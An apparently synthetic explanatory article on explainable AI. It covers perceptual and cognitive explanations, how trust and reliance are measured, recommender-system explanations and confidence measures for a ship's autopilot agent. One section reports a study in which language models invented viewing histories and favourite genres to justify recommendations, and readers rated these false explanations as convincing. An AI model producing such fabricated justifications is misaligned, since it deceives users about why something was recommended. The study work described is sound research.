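# How AI systems explain their decisions to the people who work with them: recommendations, advice and human-agent teams

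## Perceptual and cognitive explanations, and how their effects are measured

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is research that tries to make the outputs and actions of AI systems understandable to the people who deal with them. It began with the expert systems of the 1980s and revived in the 2010s, as machine-learning models that even specialists find hard to understand became widespread. Much of it is about people who receive a recommendation or advice and have to decide what to do with it. Another part is about human-agent teams, in which at least one person and one agent (a software system or robot that perceives, decides and acts with some independence) work towards a shared goal and depend on each other's actions.

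When a health-support agent advises a user to eat vegetables every day and the user asks why, it can give a perceptual or a cognitive explanation. A perceptual explanation gives the basis for the agent's judgement of the situation. For example, the agent could say that the user's food diary resembles the diaries of people who eat too few vegetables, that this judgement is about 85 percent likely to be correct, and that eating vegetables on five days a week instead of two would have changed it. This answer includes a confidence value (a number stating how likely a single output is to be correct) and the input that decided the result. A cognitive explanation gives the goals and beliefs behind an action. Here, the agent could say that its goal is a healthy lifestyle for the user and that it believes the user currently eats too few vegetables. The perceptual explanation accounts for that belief,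 which the cognitive explanation takes as given. A user who suspects that the diary is incomplete therefore needs the perceptual explanation, while one who already knows he eats no vegetables and wonders why the agent raised the subject needs the cognitive one.

### The PeCoX framework

The pairing of perceptual and cognitive explanations comes from Neerincx, van der Waa and colleagues (2018), in *Using Perceptual and Cognitive Explanations for Enhanced Human-Agent Team Performance*. They called their framework PeCoX, for perceptual-cognitive explanation, and began to develop it in transport, health care and defence. They argued that most XAI projects dealt with one well-defined topic at a time, such as the interpretability of a model or human trust in an agent, but that a human-agent team needs these topics to be addressed together.

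PeCoX divides explaining into three phases. In the generation phase, the software derives the content of an explanation from the agent's workings. The communication phase determines what the person receives and in what form, such as text or an image. The reception phase concerns how well the person understands the explanation.

The framework generates perceptual explanations with two methods. The first is a confidence measure, which estimates how likely an output is to be correct from the system's record on similar earlier cases. The second produces a contrastive explanation, which answers the question "why this and not that?" The literature calls the actual output the fact and the alternative the foil. In the vegetable example, the fact is "too few" and the foil is "enough". To choose a foil, the method has to learn from users' feedback which foil belongs to which kind of case. It then fits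 a simple model, such as a decision tree, to the system's behaviour around the current case, giving nearby cases more weight, so that the explanation can focus on what separates fact from foil. Both methods treat the underlying model as a black box, so they work with any model.

Cognitive explanations draw on the agent's beliefs, goals and emotions. An agent may hold dozens of beliefs and goals, but a person can use only a few of them, so the main problem is choosing which ones to include. Simulated emotions can help with this choice. Some agents compute an emotion from how an event affects their goals, and the goal that weighed most in that computation is a good candidate to include. An emotion can also be part of the explanation (the agent "hopes" that the user will take the advice) or be what the user wants explained.

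The first results reported by Neerincx and colleagues concern understanding and preferences: how people coped with different confidence measures, and whether adults and children prefer explanations based on goals or on beliefs. None of these results measures team performance, although the paper's title includes the words "Enhanced Human-Agent Team Performance". Neerincx and colleagues themselves noted the lack of studies with people who perform real tasks and need explanations to do so.

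Four years later, members of the same group found a gap between the generation and communication phases. Lay people often cannot interpret the output of common generation algorithms, such as a list of weights for input features. In *Exploring Effectiveness of Explanations for Appropriate Trust*, Verhagen, Mehrotra and colleagues (2022) therefore proposed an extra step between the two phases, in which designers work out the explanation's purpose, wording, visual form and fit to the user and context. Their example is an agent that estimates the calories in a plate of food. It shows a confidence score beside each ingredient it has recognised, along with pictures sorted into best, good and unsure matches.

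### Contrasts and reasons

The case for foils and goals rests largely on how people explain things to one another. Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science and concluded that people generally ask why an event happened instead of something else (the foil), which is usually something they had expected. If someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door, "because she was hot" is a good answer when the foil is leaving the door closed, but a poor one when the foil is switching on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain either action.

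Contrast also makes explanations shorter. Miller's running example is a program that sorts pictures of arthropods. A full explanation of why it labelled a picture as a spider would cover legs, eyes, wings and stinger. Explaining why it chose spider rather than beetle takes only one feature, because the animal has eight legs and beetles have six. The right feature depends on the foil. In Miller's simplified scheme, beetles and flies both have six legs, two wings and compound eyes, so only the number of eyes (two against five) explains why the program chose beetle rather than fly. People often leave the foil unspoken, and the system then has to guess it. Not all philosophers agree that every why-question has a foil. Miller cites Van Bouwel and Weber, who hold that some questions come from curiosity about how a fact fits into the world and call for an uninterrupted chain of causes.

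Miller also reports that references to probabilities explain less effectively than references to causes, a finding in some tension with the perceptual half of PeCoX. A confidence value of 85 percent does not tell the user why the agent judged the diet as it did, but it may help the user decide how far to depend on that judgement.

The argument for cognitive explanations starts from the work of the psychologist Bertram Malle, which Miller treats as the most important in this area. According to Malle, people separate intentional from unintentional behaviour. They explain a stumble only by its causes, but they can explain an intentional act by reasons, meaning the desires and beliefs the person acted on. People also do this with things that plainly have no mind. In a 1944 experiment, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed viewers a film of moving triangles and a circle, and the viewers described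 the shapes in terms of intentions and emotions. The philosopher Daniel Dennett coined the term "intentional stance" for explaining and predicting a thing's behaviour as if it followed from beliefs and goals. Dennett also distinguished two senses of "why". Someone who asks why planets are round wants to know the process that made them round ("how come?"), while someone who asks why ball bearings are round wants to know the purpose ("what for?"). Perceptual explanations mostly address the first sense and cognitive explanations the second.

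The intentional stance describes how some agents are actually designed. A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent is a program whose design follows the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of practical reasoning. Its beliefs are stored information about the world, which may be false. Its desires are states of affairs it could work towards, its goals are the desires it has adopted for active pursuit, and its intentions are the goals it has committed to by starting on a plan. The program repeatedly takes in new events, lists the plans that could apply, selects among them, carries out a step, and drops intentions that it has achieved or that have become impossible. If the vegetable adviser were built this way, a diary entry would update its belief about the user's diet. That belief and the health goal would together make the plan "give advice" applicable, and the explanation could report exactly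 that belief and that goal.

A neural network has no such list, so a sentence about its goals may be what Miller calls a justification, a reason why a decision is good that doesn't necessarily describe how the system reached it.

### The assumed chain from explanation to performance

The usual hypothesis about how explanations help teams, stated in *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018), is that good and satisfying explanations help users form a good mental model of the system, which lets them trust it appropriately and perform well with it. In this chain, explanation improves understanding, and understanding calibrates trust, bringing it into line with the system's real reliability. Calibrated trust produces appropriate reliance, where the person follows the agent when it is right and overrules it when it is wrong, and this raises the team's performance. *Explanation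 in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a review from the XAI programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, puts the same parts in a different order, with better mental models and better performance leading to appropriate trust. This difference between two closely related documents suggests that much of the chain was conjecture.

Each link needs its own measure, and understanding needs two, because people can feel that they understand something without understanding it. Hoffman and colleagues built a questionnaire, the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, to measure the feeling. Thirty-five participants at a DARPA-sponsored meeting judged its items, which were consistent with one another. The evidence that the scale separates good explanations from bad ones is weaker. Eight volunteers gave good explanations an average of 42.75 points and deliberately bad ones 30.00, but this difference, though large,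 did not reach the usual threshold of statistical significance. One candidate item asked whether the explanation lets the user judge when to trust the system and when not to, but a user can sincerely agree with it and still follow wrong advice.

Measuring actual understanding requires a test. Gyevnar and Towers (2025) collected several in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* and illustrated them with a small game in which an AI-controlled soldier protects farmers from skeletons. After seeing explanations, participants predict the soldier's next move, pick its goal from a list, or say what change in the world would make it act differently. These tests have a weakness, particularly with cognitive explanations, because an explanation that names the agent's goal also gives participants the answer to a question about that goal.

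Trust and reliance are the next two links, and researchers have often confused them. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022), in *Trust and Reliance in XAI*, adopt John Lee and Katrina See's definition of trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Researchers can't observe attitudes directly, so they measure trust with questionnaires, whereas reliance is behaviour they can observe. When the advice is a number, one common measure of reliance is the weight of advice, which is how far the person moves from their first estimate towards the advice, as a share of the distance between the two. Someone who guesses 100, receives the advice 140 and settles on 120 has a weight of advice of 0.5.

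Scharowski and colleagues point out that two experiments with seemingly contradictory findings measured trust in different ways. Lai and Tan reported that explanations increased trust in a system that detected fake hotel reviews, based on how often people followed the system. Cheng and colleagues used a survey scale and reported that explaining an algorithm for university admissions left trust unchanged.

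Trust questionnaires are a poor substitute for records of people's decisions, because the two can diverge. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a survey of experiments on user trust, found discrepancies between self-report and behaviour in several of them. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who scored higher on a questionnaire about relying on the AI followed its advice more often, but the correlation was 0.425, so the questionnaire accounted for only about 18 percent of the variation in behaviour. Workload, self-confidence and the risk of the task also affect what people do.

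### One hundred decisions

Measuring how often people follow the AI is not enough either, because they can follow it more often without making better decisions. Suppose a person makes 100 yes-or-no decisions with advice from an AI that is right 80 times. With only two options, overruling wrong advice always gives the right answer. Without explanations, the person follows 60 of the 80 right recommendations and 5 of the 20 wrong ones. That makes 75 correct decisions, 60 from following and 15 from overruling. Explanations then make the advice more persuasive, and the person follows 70 right recommendations and 15 wrong ones. Reliance rises from 65 to 85 recommendations, but the number of correct decisions is still 75 (70 from following and 5 from overruling).

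| Behaviour | Right advice followed (of 80) | Wrong advice followed (of 20) | Total followed | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 60 | 5 | 65 | 75 |
| With persuasive explanations | 70 | 15 | 85 | 75 |
| Following 85 percent at random | 68 | 17 | 85 | 71 |
| Following with discernment | 75 | 10 | 85 | 85 |
| Following always | 80 | 20 | 100 | 80 |

Three of the rows have the same total of 85, but their results range from 71 to 85. The joint score is 80, minus the right recommendations the person overrules, plus the wrong ones they overrule. To do better than the AI alone, the person must overrule more wrong recommendations than right ones. Since there are four times as many right ones, the rate of overruling must be more than four times as high for wrong advice as for right advice. Only the row with discernment meets this condition. If the person alone would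 also have scored below 85, that row shows complementary performance, a joint result better than either the person or the AI achieves alone. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, call the prospect of people complementing the AI a central promise of keeping a human in the loop.

Accuracy can also mislead. Suppose an AI is right in 80 of 100 decisions with two options. A person who follows 65 percent of its recommendations at random can expect 59 correct decisions, and one who follows 85 percent at random can expect 71, though the second is no better at spotting errors. *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy* (Schoeffer et al.) makes the general point that when people cannot tell right advice from wrong, they become more accurate by following a sufficiently good AI more blindly, but they cannot complement it. *A Decision Theoretic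 Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates two losses, one from following the AI too often or too seldom and one from failing to tell cases apart, and measures both against what a rational decision-maker could achieve on the same task. The person with 71 correct decisions loses nine by following too seldom, because always following would have given 80.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (November 2026) reports an experiment close to the invented case. It tested advice from an AI that combines several kinds of input, with and without explanations in ordinary language. Explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when people received a single combined verdict and by 3.8 points when the advice was broken down. The gain came from people following correct advice more often. They overruled wrong advice no more often with explanations (37.7 percent of the time) than without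 them (40.0 percent).

### What studies measure now

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews how researchers deal with this problem. The review kept 22 of 729 search results, all studies that measured appropriate reliance through behaviour, and found no agreed measure. About ten studies took what the review calls the traditional view, which compares only the AI's advice with the person's final decision. In this view, accepting wrong advice is over-reliance and rejecting right advice is under-reliance. Ten took a view introduced by Max Schemmer and colleagues in 2023, which also uses the decision the person made before seeing the advice. This matters because, when the AI agrees with a right answer the person would have given anyway, the traditional view counts a success for reliance even though the advice changed nothing.

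Schemmer's group counts only cases where the advice conflicts with the person's first answer and one of the two is right. Relative AI reliance is the rate at which people switch when their first answer is wrong and the advice is right. Relative self-reliance is the rate at which people keep their first answer when it is right and the advice is wrong. The remaining two studies in the review examined whether the AI's influence helped or harmed the final decision.

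In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that contained examples led to higher relative AI reliance than explanations by input features, and to lower relative self-reliance than no explanation. The estimates are imprecise (the drop in self-reliance could be anywhere from 1.0 to 24.6 percent), but the pattern matches that of the persuasive explanations in the table above. People accepted more good advice and also gave up more good answers of their own. A single average could have hidden both changes. Raees and Papangelis list explanations by example and by feature among the interventions that had no effect on appropriate reliance. They report better results for cognitive forcing, which makes people think about a case before they accept the advice.

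Their figures also show that a typical experiment covers little of the assumed chain. Sixteen of the 22 studies reported decision accuracy, but only four asked participants how well they understood the advice. Twenty relied on lay people or crowd workers, and seven simulated the AI. Almost all used tasks with a fixed right answer, but there is often no such answer for the text a language model produces.

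Relative reliance can be hard to measure in teams because it depends on the decision a person makes before seeing the advice. Twenty of the studies had people decide first, see the advice and then decide again, but when a robot and a person clear a building together, there may be no first decision to record. For such settings, Gyevnar and Towers suggest measuring the team's score, the time it takes, and the number of conflicts, such as when two members attempt the same sub-task or block each other's way. They note that a team can score highly without any explanation, so an experiment needs a comparison group that receives none.

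How far a result from one team applies to another is also uncertain. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, sorted 53 experimental papers into five types of team by features such as how much members depend on one another and who leads. Teams with the same label included a person and an AI checking faces at the door of a restricted building, and two people and an AI taking reconnaissance photographs from the air. A study showing that an explanation helps the first team does not establish that it would help the second.

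## Film and product recommendations: why the system suggests this item

A recommender system predicts which items in a large catalogue, such as films, books or cameras, a particular person will like. Many shops and streaming services add a short reason to each suggestion. Unlike the advice in the 100 yes-or-no decisions above, a suggested film is not simply right or wrong. The closest measure of whether it was right is how much the person likes the film after watching it, but few researchers ask people at that point. The company behind the system also usually has its own interest in people accepting the suggestion.

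### From ratings to a reason

Collaborative filtering relies on ratings by similar users. The system looks for people whose past ratings resemble the user's, whom researchers call neighbours. To predict the user's rating of a film, it averages the neighbours' ratings, giving more weight to those who resemble the user more. Suppose that Ana has not seen a certain film and five of her neighbours have:

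| Neighbour | Similarity to Ana | Rating (1 to 5 stars) | Similarity × rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 0.9 | 5 | 4.5 |
| Carla | 0.8 | 4 | 3.2 |
| Dev | 0.7 | 4 | 2.8 |
| Eva | 0.4 | 5 | 2.0 |
| Finn | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Total | 3.0 | | 12.7 |

The predicted rating is 12.7 divided by 3.0, or 4.2 stars. (Real systems often correct first for the fact that some people rate everything generously.) To explain the prediction, the system can show Ana a histogram of her neighbours' ratings:

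| Neighbours' ratings | Number of neighbours |
|---|---|
| Good (4 or 5 stars) | ■■■■ |
| Neutral (3 stars) | |
| Bad (1 or 2 stars) | ■ |

The histogram shows real inputs to the prediction but omits the similarities. If Finn resembled Ana most (0.9) and Ben least (0.2), the prediction would fall to 3.3, but the histogram would still show four good ratings and one bad one.

Content-based methods recommend items based on their features, such as genre, director or the words in a description. The system learns from the user's ratings how much each feature counts for or against an item. If Ana's weights are +2 for "space", +1 for "survival" and −2 for "musical", a film about survival in space scores 3, and the explanation can name "space" and "survival". It can also list the films Ana rated that led to those weights.

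In the PeCoX framework, all of these are perceptual explanations. They give the inputs behind a judgement about Ana's taste but leave out any goal, including selling her something.

### Which displays persuade

Herlocker, Konstan and Riedl (2000), in *Explaining Collaborative Filtering Recommendations*, showed 21 displays to 78 users of MovieLens, a film-recommendation website run by researchers at the University of Minnesota. After each display, participants rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to see the recommended film. Two displays added no information to the recommendation and served as a baseline, and the average rating for each was about 4.5.

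A histogram that grouped the neighbours' ratings into good, neutral and bad, like Ana's, was the most convincing, with a score of 5.25. A statement that MovieLens had predicted the user's ratings correctly 80 percent of the time in the past scored 5.19, even though it gives no reason for suggesting this particular film.

Statistical detail persuaded people less. A graph of the neighbours by similarity and rating, which showed the information the histogram omits, averaged 4.36. A display of the number of neighbours and their average correlation with the user scored 4.08, and the film's average rating among all users scored lowest, at 3.94. These scores are below the baseline, which suggests that a badly chosen explanation can put people off an item they would otherwise have considered.

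All these figures are stated intentions about a film nobody had watched, so they measure only persuasion. In a second experiment, Herlocker and colleagues tested whether explanations helped MovieLens users choose films they went on to like. They found no clear improvement, although 86 percent of the users who answered a survey wanted the site to add explanations.

### Promoting an item or helping people judge it

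Bilgic and Mooney (2005), in *Explaining Recommendations*, objected that a persuasive explanation may raise expectations too high. Someone who buys a book because of such an explanation and then dislikes it has reason to distrust the next recommendation. They proposed measuring how well an explanation helps people judge an item. A person rates the item from the explanation alone, tries it, and rates it again. A smaller gap between the two ratings indicates a better explanation.

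Their own experiment used a book recommender, and participants read online reviews instead of the books. It compared a histogram of neighbours' ratings, keywords from the book's description, and a list of the reader's own earlier ratings that had most influenced the recommendation. The histogram, the type of display that had persuaded MovieLens users best, led people to overestimate the books. Their estimates were more accurate with the keywords and the earlier ratings. Gedikli et al., who later worked on keyword explanations, also concluded from this experiment that explanations based on neighbours' ratings promote items well but make their true quality harder to judge.

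Averaging the gaps can hide errors because positive and negative gaps cancel out. If Ana expects to give one film 6 points out of 7 and then gives it 4, and expects to give another 3 but gives it 5, her average gap is zero, although she misjudged both films by two points. Bilgic and Mooney therefore also checked whether the first and second ratings correlated. Later researchers have averaged the sizes of the gaps, ignoring their signs, which gives Ana an average of 2.

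Gedikli, Jannach and Ge (2014), in *How Should I Explain?*, compared ten explanation types for film recommendations on several measures. Two were new displays that used tag clouds, which are clusters of keywords with the more important words in larger type. Tag clouds about a film's content did particularly well on user satisfaction and on how transparent the system seemed to users. They also took more mental effort to use, so explanations that users like may slow them down.

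### Seven aims, and where they conflict

In *Evaluating the effectiveness of explanations for recommender systems* (2012), Tintarev and Masthoff distinguished seven aims an explanation can have and argued that every evaluation should state which of them it measures.

| Aim | What the explanation should do | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Show how the system works | Whether users can say why an item appeared |
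| Scrutability | Let users tell the system it is wrong | Whether users manage to correct a false assumption |
| Trust | Raise users' confidence in the system | A questionnaire |
| Effectiveness | Help users make good decisions | The gap between ratings before and after trying the item |
| Persuasiveness | Convince users to try or buy | How likely users say they are to accept the item |
| Efficiency | Help users decide faster | Time taken to decide |
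| Satisfaction | Make the system easier or more pleasant to use | Users' ratings of the explanation |

An explanation can meet one aim and miss another. "It is a funny comedy" may be effective because it helps Ana decide, but it is not transparent if the system chose the film from her neighbours' ratings. As an aim in this list, trust means more confidence in the system, whether or not that confidence is warranted. Calibrated trust is a different goal, which for a poor system would require an explanation that lowers confidence. Transparency can lower confidence, since people who see how a system works may think less of it.

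Bilgic and Mooney's histogram showed a conflict between persuasiveness and effectiveness. Tintarev and Masthoff found a second conflict, between satisfaction and effectiveness, when they tested whether explanations work better if they mention the features a particular user cares about. The MovieLens experiment had given this idea some support, because people differed widely in how they responded to being told that a film starred a favourite actor. Tintarev and Masthoff ran four experiments, three on films and one on digital cameras, and picked the items at random to see how the explanations worked for poor matches as well as good ones.

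In the camera experiment, 47 participants first stated which features mattered to them. One group then saw a bar chart of customer ratings, another saw each camera's type, brand and price, and a third saw the three features each participant had rated most important. Participants rated each camera from 1 to 7, read reviews on Amazon, and rated it again. They also rated the explanation, and could decline to rate a camera if they had no opinion.

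Reading reviews is a doubtful substitute for experiencing a product, especially as most of the camera reviews were favourable. In the last experiment, 48 participants therefore watched up to three short films each. The simple explanation was whether a film ranked among the top 50 short films on the film website IMDb. The feature-based explanations consisted of genres and a detail such as the director or an actor.

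| Explanation | Cameras: average gap | Cameras: satisfaction (1 to 7) | Cameras: no opinion | Short films: average gap | Short films: satisfaction (1 to 7) | Short films: no opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple (bar chart or top-50 list) | 1.77 | 2.83 | 23.9% | 1.09 | 2.55 | 28.9% |
| Features, not personalized | 1.14 | 2.38 | 16.7% | 1.78 | 3.51 | 7.0% |
| Features, personalized | 1.88 | 3.27 | 1.6% | 1.69 | 3.21 | 11.4% |

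For cameras, people liked personalized explanations better than the fixed list of type, brand and price, but judged the cameras less accurately with them, and both differences were statistically significant. Almost everyone who saw a personalized explanation felt able to form an opinion, though it was often inaccurate. Tintarev and Masthoff suggest that personalized explanations create stronger expectations. For example, a viewer who reads that a favourite actor stars in a film may expect to love it, then find that the actor has only a minor role.

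The conflict did not recur in the same form when people watched real films. Personalized explanations were no longer the most popular, partly because participants did not recognise the actors and directors of obscure short films. The top-50 list produced the smallest gap, but partly because the measure can make an uninformative explanation look effective. Someone who learns little from an explanation tends to choose the middle of the scale, and a rating of 4 out of 7 can be wrong by at most 3 points, whereas a rating of 7 can be wrong by 6. The measure also ignores people who decline to rate an item, which happened in 28.9 percent of cases with the top-50 list.

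The measure treats overestimating an item by two points, which leads to disappointment, as equally bad as underestimating it by two points, which leads to a pleasant surprise. In an earlier study by the same researchers, users found overestimation less helpful than underestimation, and minded it more for expensive purchases.

Personalizing the explanations did not make people's judgements significantly more accurate in any of the four experiments, but an explanation of any kind helped people form an opinion. In the short-film experiment, participants declined to rate a film in 35.6 percent of cases when they knew only its title, and in 15.9 percent after they read an explanation.

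### Explanations written by language models

Language models can easily produce personalized explanations by turning ratings from similar users, film features or a viewing history into fluent text. But a different program chooses the film, so the stated reason may not be why that program chose it.

People generally like explanations that refer to their own tastes. In an online experiment with 759 people, Feng, Feuerriegel and Shrestha (2025), in *Contextualizing Recommendation Explanations with LLMs*, compared a language model's generic explanations with contextualized ones, which drew on the user's viewing history. The contextualized explanations increased people's intention to watch the films, and more references to films from their history increased it further. In 30 follow-up interviews, people said that too much detail felt redundant and that the explanation had to fit their preferences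 in genre and story. *Can Explanations Improve Recommendations?* (2025) reports a preference share of 58 to 64 percent, depending on the scenario, for explanations from RecPIE, a system that optimizes its explanations to help predict what users will like.

Intentions and preferences do not show whether people choose better. Manderlier, Lecron and colleagues (2025), in *From latent factors to language*, came closer to testing this by asking people what they thought of recommended films, with and without an explanation. Their recommender describes each user as a mixture of five user types and predicts the user's rating by averaging the types' ratings in those proportions. Suppose Ana is 60 percent "Thought Provoker", a type that likes *Parasite* and *Fight Club*, and 40 percent "Epic Enthusiast", a type that likes *Braveheart*. If the first type would give a film 5 stars and the second 3, the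 predicted rating for Ana is 4.2.

The participants were 326 students and staff at a Belgian university, who had each rated ten films beforehand. Every participant received three recommendations. One group saw no explanations. For the other groups, a language model wrote explanations from the user types and their weights, from films the person had liked, or from both. The groups' opinions of the recommended films did not differ significantly. People who saw explanations tended to agree that these made them more likely to watch the film, but the group without explanations could not answer that question, so there is no comparison. The participants did not rate the films again after watching them, so the study did not measure effectiveness in Tintarev and Masthoff's sense.

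The same experiment shows that an explanation can seem more transparent without better reflecting how the system works. Participants judged the explanations that mentioned films they had liked to be slightly more transparent than those written from the user types. Yet this recommender never compares a new film with an old favourite. It uses past ratings only to determine the user's mixture of types. Manderlier and colleagues suggest that familiar titles make an explanation easier to relate to. Another reason may be that they told the language model to leave out the mathematical method and the weights of the user types, which are what make this recommender interpretable. One resulting explanation recommends *Forrest Gump* for its "epic and emotional story", and a reader could not work out from it how the system chose the film.

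### Convincing text without facts

*The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues, September 2026) went further by including explanations that could not be factual. The experiment used a recommender that follows links between films in a database. It might go from *Interstellar*, which the user has watched, to the genre "drama", and from there to *Dark Water*, another drama. This path is the system's actual reason for recommending *Dark Water*, and a language model can put it into a sentence. In other versions, the researchers withheld the path, and in some they withheld the user's viewing history as well. The language model then invented a history or a favourite genre.

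The researchers showed 216 people five kinds of explanation and asked them to rate each from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including satisfaction, transparency and persuasiveness. The highest average, 3.63, went to explanations that the language model wrote without information about the user's tastes or how the system worked. The researchers told it only that the reader was a lay person and that the explanation should make the system more transparent. Explanations from the real path had the lowest average, 3.12.

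This does not mean that people prefer falsehoods, because they gave higher ratings to longer and denser text in general. The explanations from the real path averaged about 28 words, while the longest kind in the study averaged about 150. The participants were also judging recommendations meant for other users, so they couldn't check claims about taste against their own memory. People may notice an invented favourite genre more easily when it is supposed to be theirs. The experiment does show that high ratings for transparency are no evidence that an explanation is true. Of the six qualities, participants rated scrutability highest, agreeing that the explanations would help them notice wrong recommendations.

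People who saw the same kind of explanation also disagreed widely. Their agreement ranged from 0.04 to 0.11 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0.67 is the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. An explanation that does best on average may therefore suit a particular user badly.

Wardatzky and colleagues also had 14 language models rate the explanations, to find out whether models could stand in for people when designers choose among many drafts. Like people, the models rated the explanations from the real path lowest, with an even lower average (2.61). Larger models agreed with people more than smaller ones did, but still only moderately. Neither people nor models reliably noticed invented content, so a designer who picked the highest-rated drafts could easily pick false ones. The researchers recommend checking the facts separately.

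Such a check has to compare the explanation with the recommender, but common ways of training and scoring explanations don't make this comparison. According to *FIRE* (2025), many systems learn to write explanations that resemble customer reviews. It reproduces one, generated for an Amazon product, that begins "i 'm not a big fan of mel gibson". A sentence like this may score well on textual similarity to a real review without giving any reason for the recommendation. *FIRE* proposes judging explanations partly by whether they are based on the model's actual decision logic (faithfulness) and partly by whether they link an item's features to the user's preferences.

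An explanation can be both useful and faithful. *Can Explanations Improve Recommendations?* tested whether RecPIE's explanations reflected the model's workings and whether they reflected the user's reasons. They matched or outperformed those of competing methods, even though RecPIE optimizes them for prediction, not faithfulness. The paper interprets this to mean that an explanation that captures why people really like an item will do well on both counts.

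### What EU law requires

Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, requires online platforms to disclose the main parameters of their recommender systems in plain language in their terms and conditions. Platforms must state at least which criteria matter most in determining what a user sees and why they matter as much as they do. They must also describe any options users have for changing these parameters. If there are several, users must be able to switch between them directly from the part of the interface that shows the recommendations.

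This duty concerns the system as a whole, so a platform can meet it without telling Ana why it suggested a particular film. It covers marketplaces and video-sharing sites, which publish what their users supply, but generally not a streaming service that offers only its own catalogue. Very small companies are exempt.

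## A ship's autopilot: telling the operator how sure the system is

Following wrong advice can do more harm on a ship connected to an oil rig than when choosing a film. It can cause an oil spill, so the operator needs to know how much to rely on each piece of advice.

Such ships often hold their position with a dynamic positioning system, which uses the thrusters against wind, waves and current. According to Kongsberg's *How dynamic positioning changed offshore operations forever* (2025), one manufacturer alone has installed more than 4,000 of these systems, on vessels from drilling platforms to cruise ships. An operator on the bridge supervises the system during work such as drilling, diving and cable laying. Reports of accidents and near misses indicate that operators sometimes misread the situation (Hurlen, Skjerve and Bye, 2019).

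In calm weather the operator has little to do. Researchers at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, therefore designed an agent that predicts whether the ship will drift and advises the operator whether to stay at the workstation or do other tasks. The agent in *ICM* (van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2018) used a neural network trained on data from a simulated ship holding its position, with weather data from a buoy in the North Sea. The network predicted whether the ship would be less than 5, 5 to 10 or more than 10 metres out of position 15 minutes later. It was right in 96.59 percent of cases, so the operator has to recognise the few in which it is wrong.

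### Confidence from similar past cases

The researchers proposed to derive a confidence value from what happened in similar situations. They called the method the Intuitive Certainty Measure at first and the Intuitive Confidence Measure in van der Waa, van Diggelen and Neerincx (2018), *The Design and Validation of an Intuitive Confidence Measure*. The fullest account, by van der Waa, Schoonderwoerd and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable confidence measures for decision support systems*, renames it the Interpretable Confidence Measure (ICM). It is the kind of measure that the PeCoX framework uses for perceptual explanations. The calculation has four steps:

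1. Update the memory. The software stores past cases, each consisting of the sensor readings and what the ship then did. In the simplest version, each new case replaces the oldest one.
2. Select similar cases. The software finds the stored cases closest to the current situation, for example the nearest eight.
3. Separate them. Cases in which the outcome matches the current advice support it, and the others contradict it.
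4. Compute the value. Each case has a weight, and the formula is:

confidence value = (supporting weight − contradicting weight) ÷ total weight

The result lies between −1 and 1. Suppose the agent predicts that the ship will hold its position. The ship did so in six of the eight most similar cases and drifted in the other two. If all eight cases have equal weight, the result is (6 − 2) ÷ 8, or 0.5. The agent can explain this result by showing the operator the eight cases.

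On the newer scale, a value of 0.5 means that the advice fits 75 percent of the similar cases, but it is easy to misread as a 50 percent chance of being right. The original version of the measure would have given 0.75. An even split gives 0 on the newer scale, and a negative value means that past experience counts against the advice.

More refined versions give more weight to cases that are more similar to the current one. If the six supporting cases have a weight of 0.4 each and the two contradicting ones 0.9 each, the totals are 2.4 and 1.8. The value falls to (2.4 − 1.8) ÷ (2.4 + 1.8), or about 0.14, because the two most similar situations ended in drift.

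The formula uses only the outcomes of past cases, not the network's earlier predictions. In effect, the past cases provide a second, simpler prediction, and the confidence value is high when the two predictions agree. This is why the method works with any model, but it also means that both predictions can be wrong in the same situations.

In an unfamiliar situation, for example, even the nearest cases may be only distantly related to the current one. The formula can still give the same value as it would for very similar cases, because it divides by the total weight. In a storm worse than any in the memory, the eight nearest cases would all be milder storms. If the ship held its position in all of them, the confidence value would be 1.

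Tomsett, Preece and colleagues (2020), in *Rapid Trust Calibration through Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware AI*, distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance, as when similar conditions only sometimes lead to drift, while epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of relevant data. They argue that users need to know about epistemic uncertainty in particular, because an explanation of an output can be meaningless when the input is unlike anything in the training data. A single ICM value does not separate the two kinds, but an operator who sees the past cases might notice that they were all milder storms than the current one.

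The value also has to be precise enough for the decision. Suppose that being away from the bridge during a drift is 100 times as bad as staying there needlessly. The operator should leave only if the chance of drift is below about 1 percent. Eight similar cases are too few to show that the chance is that low, even if the ship held its position in all eight.

### Softmax, Platt scaling and the ship data

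Neural networks usually produce their own confidence value. The last layer gives a raw score for each possible answer, and a function called softmax converts these scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results. If the scores for the three drift classes are 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the network's confidence in "less than 5 metres" is 67 percent.

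These percentages need not match how often the network is right. If they were calibrated, answers given with 80 percent confidence would be right 80 percent of the time. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) note in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* that modern neural networks do not produce calibrated softmax values by themselves. Platt scaling corrects a model's scores by fitting an S-shaped curve to cases with known answers. If answers given with 90 percent confidence were right only 75 percent of the time, the curve can lower 90 to about 75.

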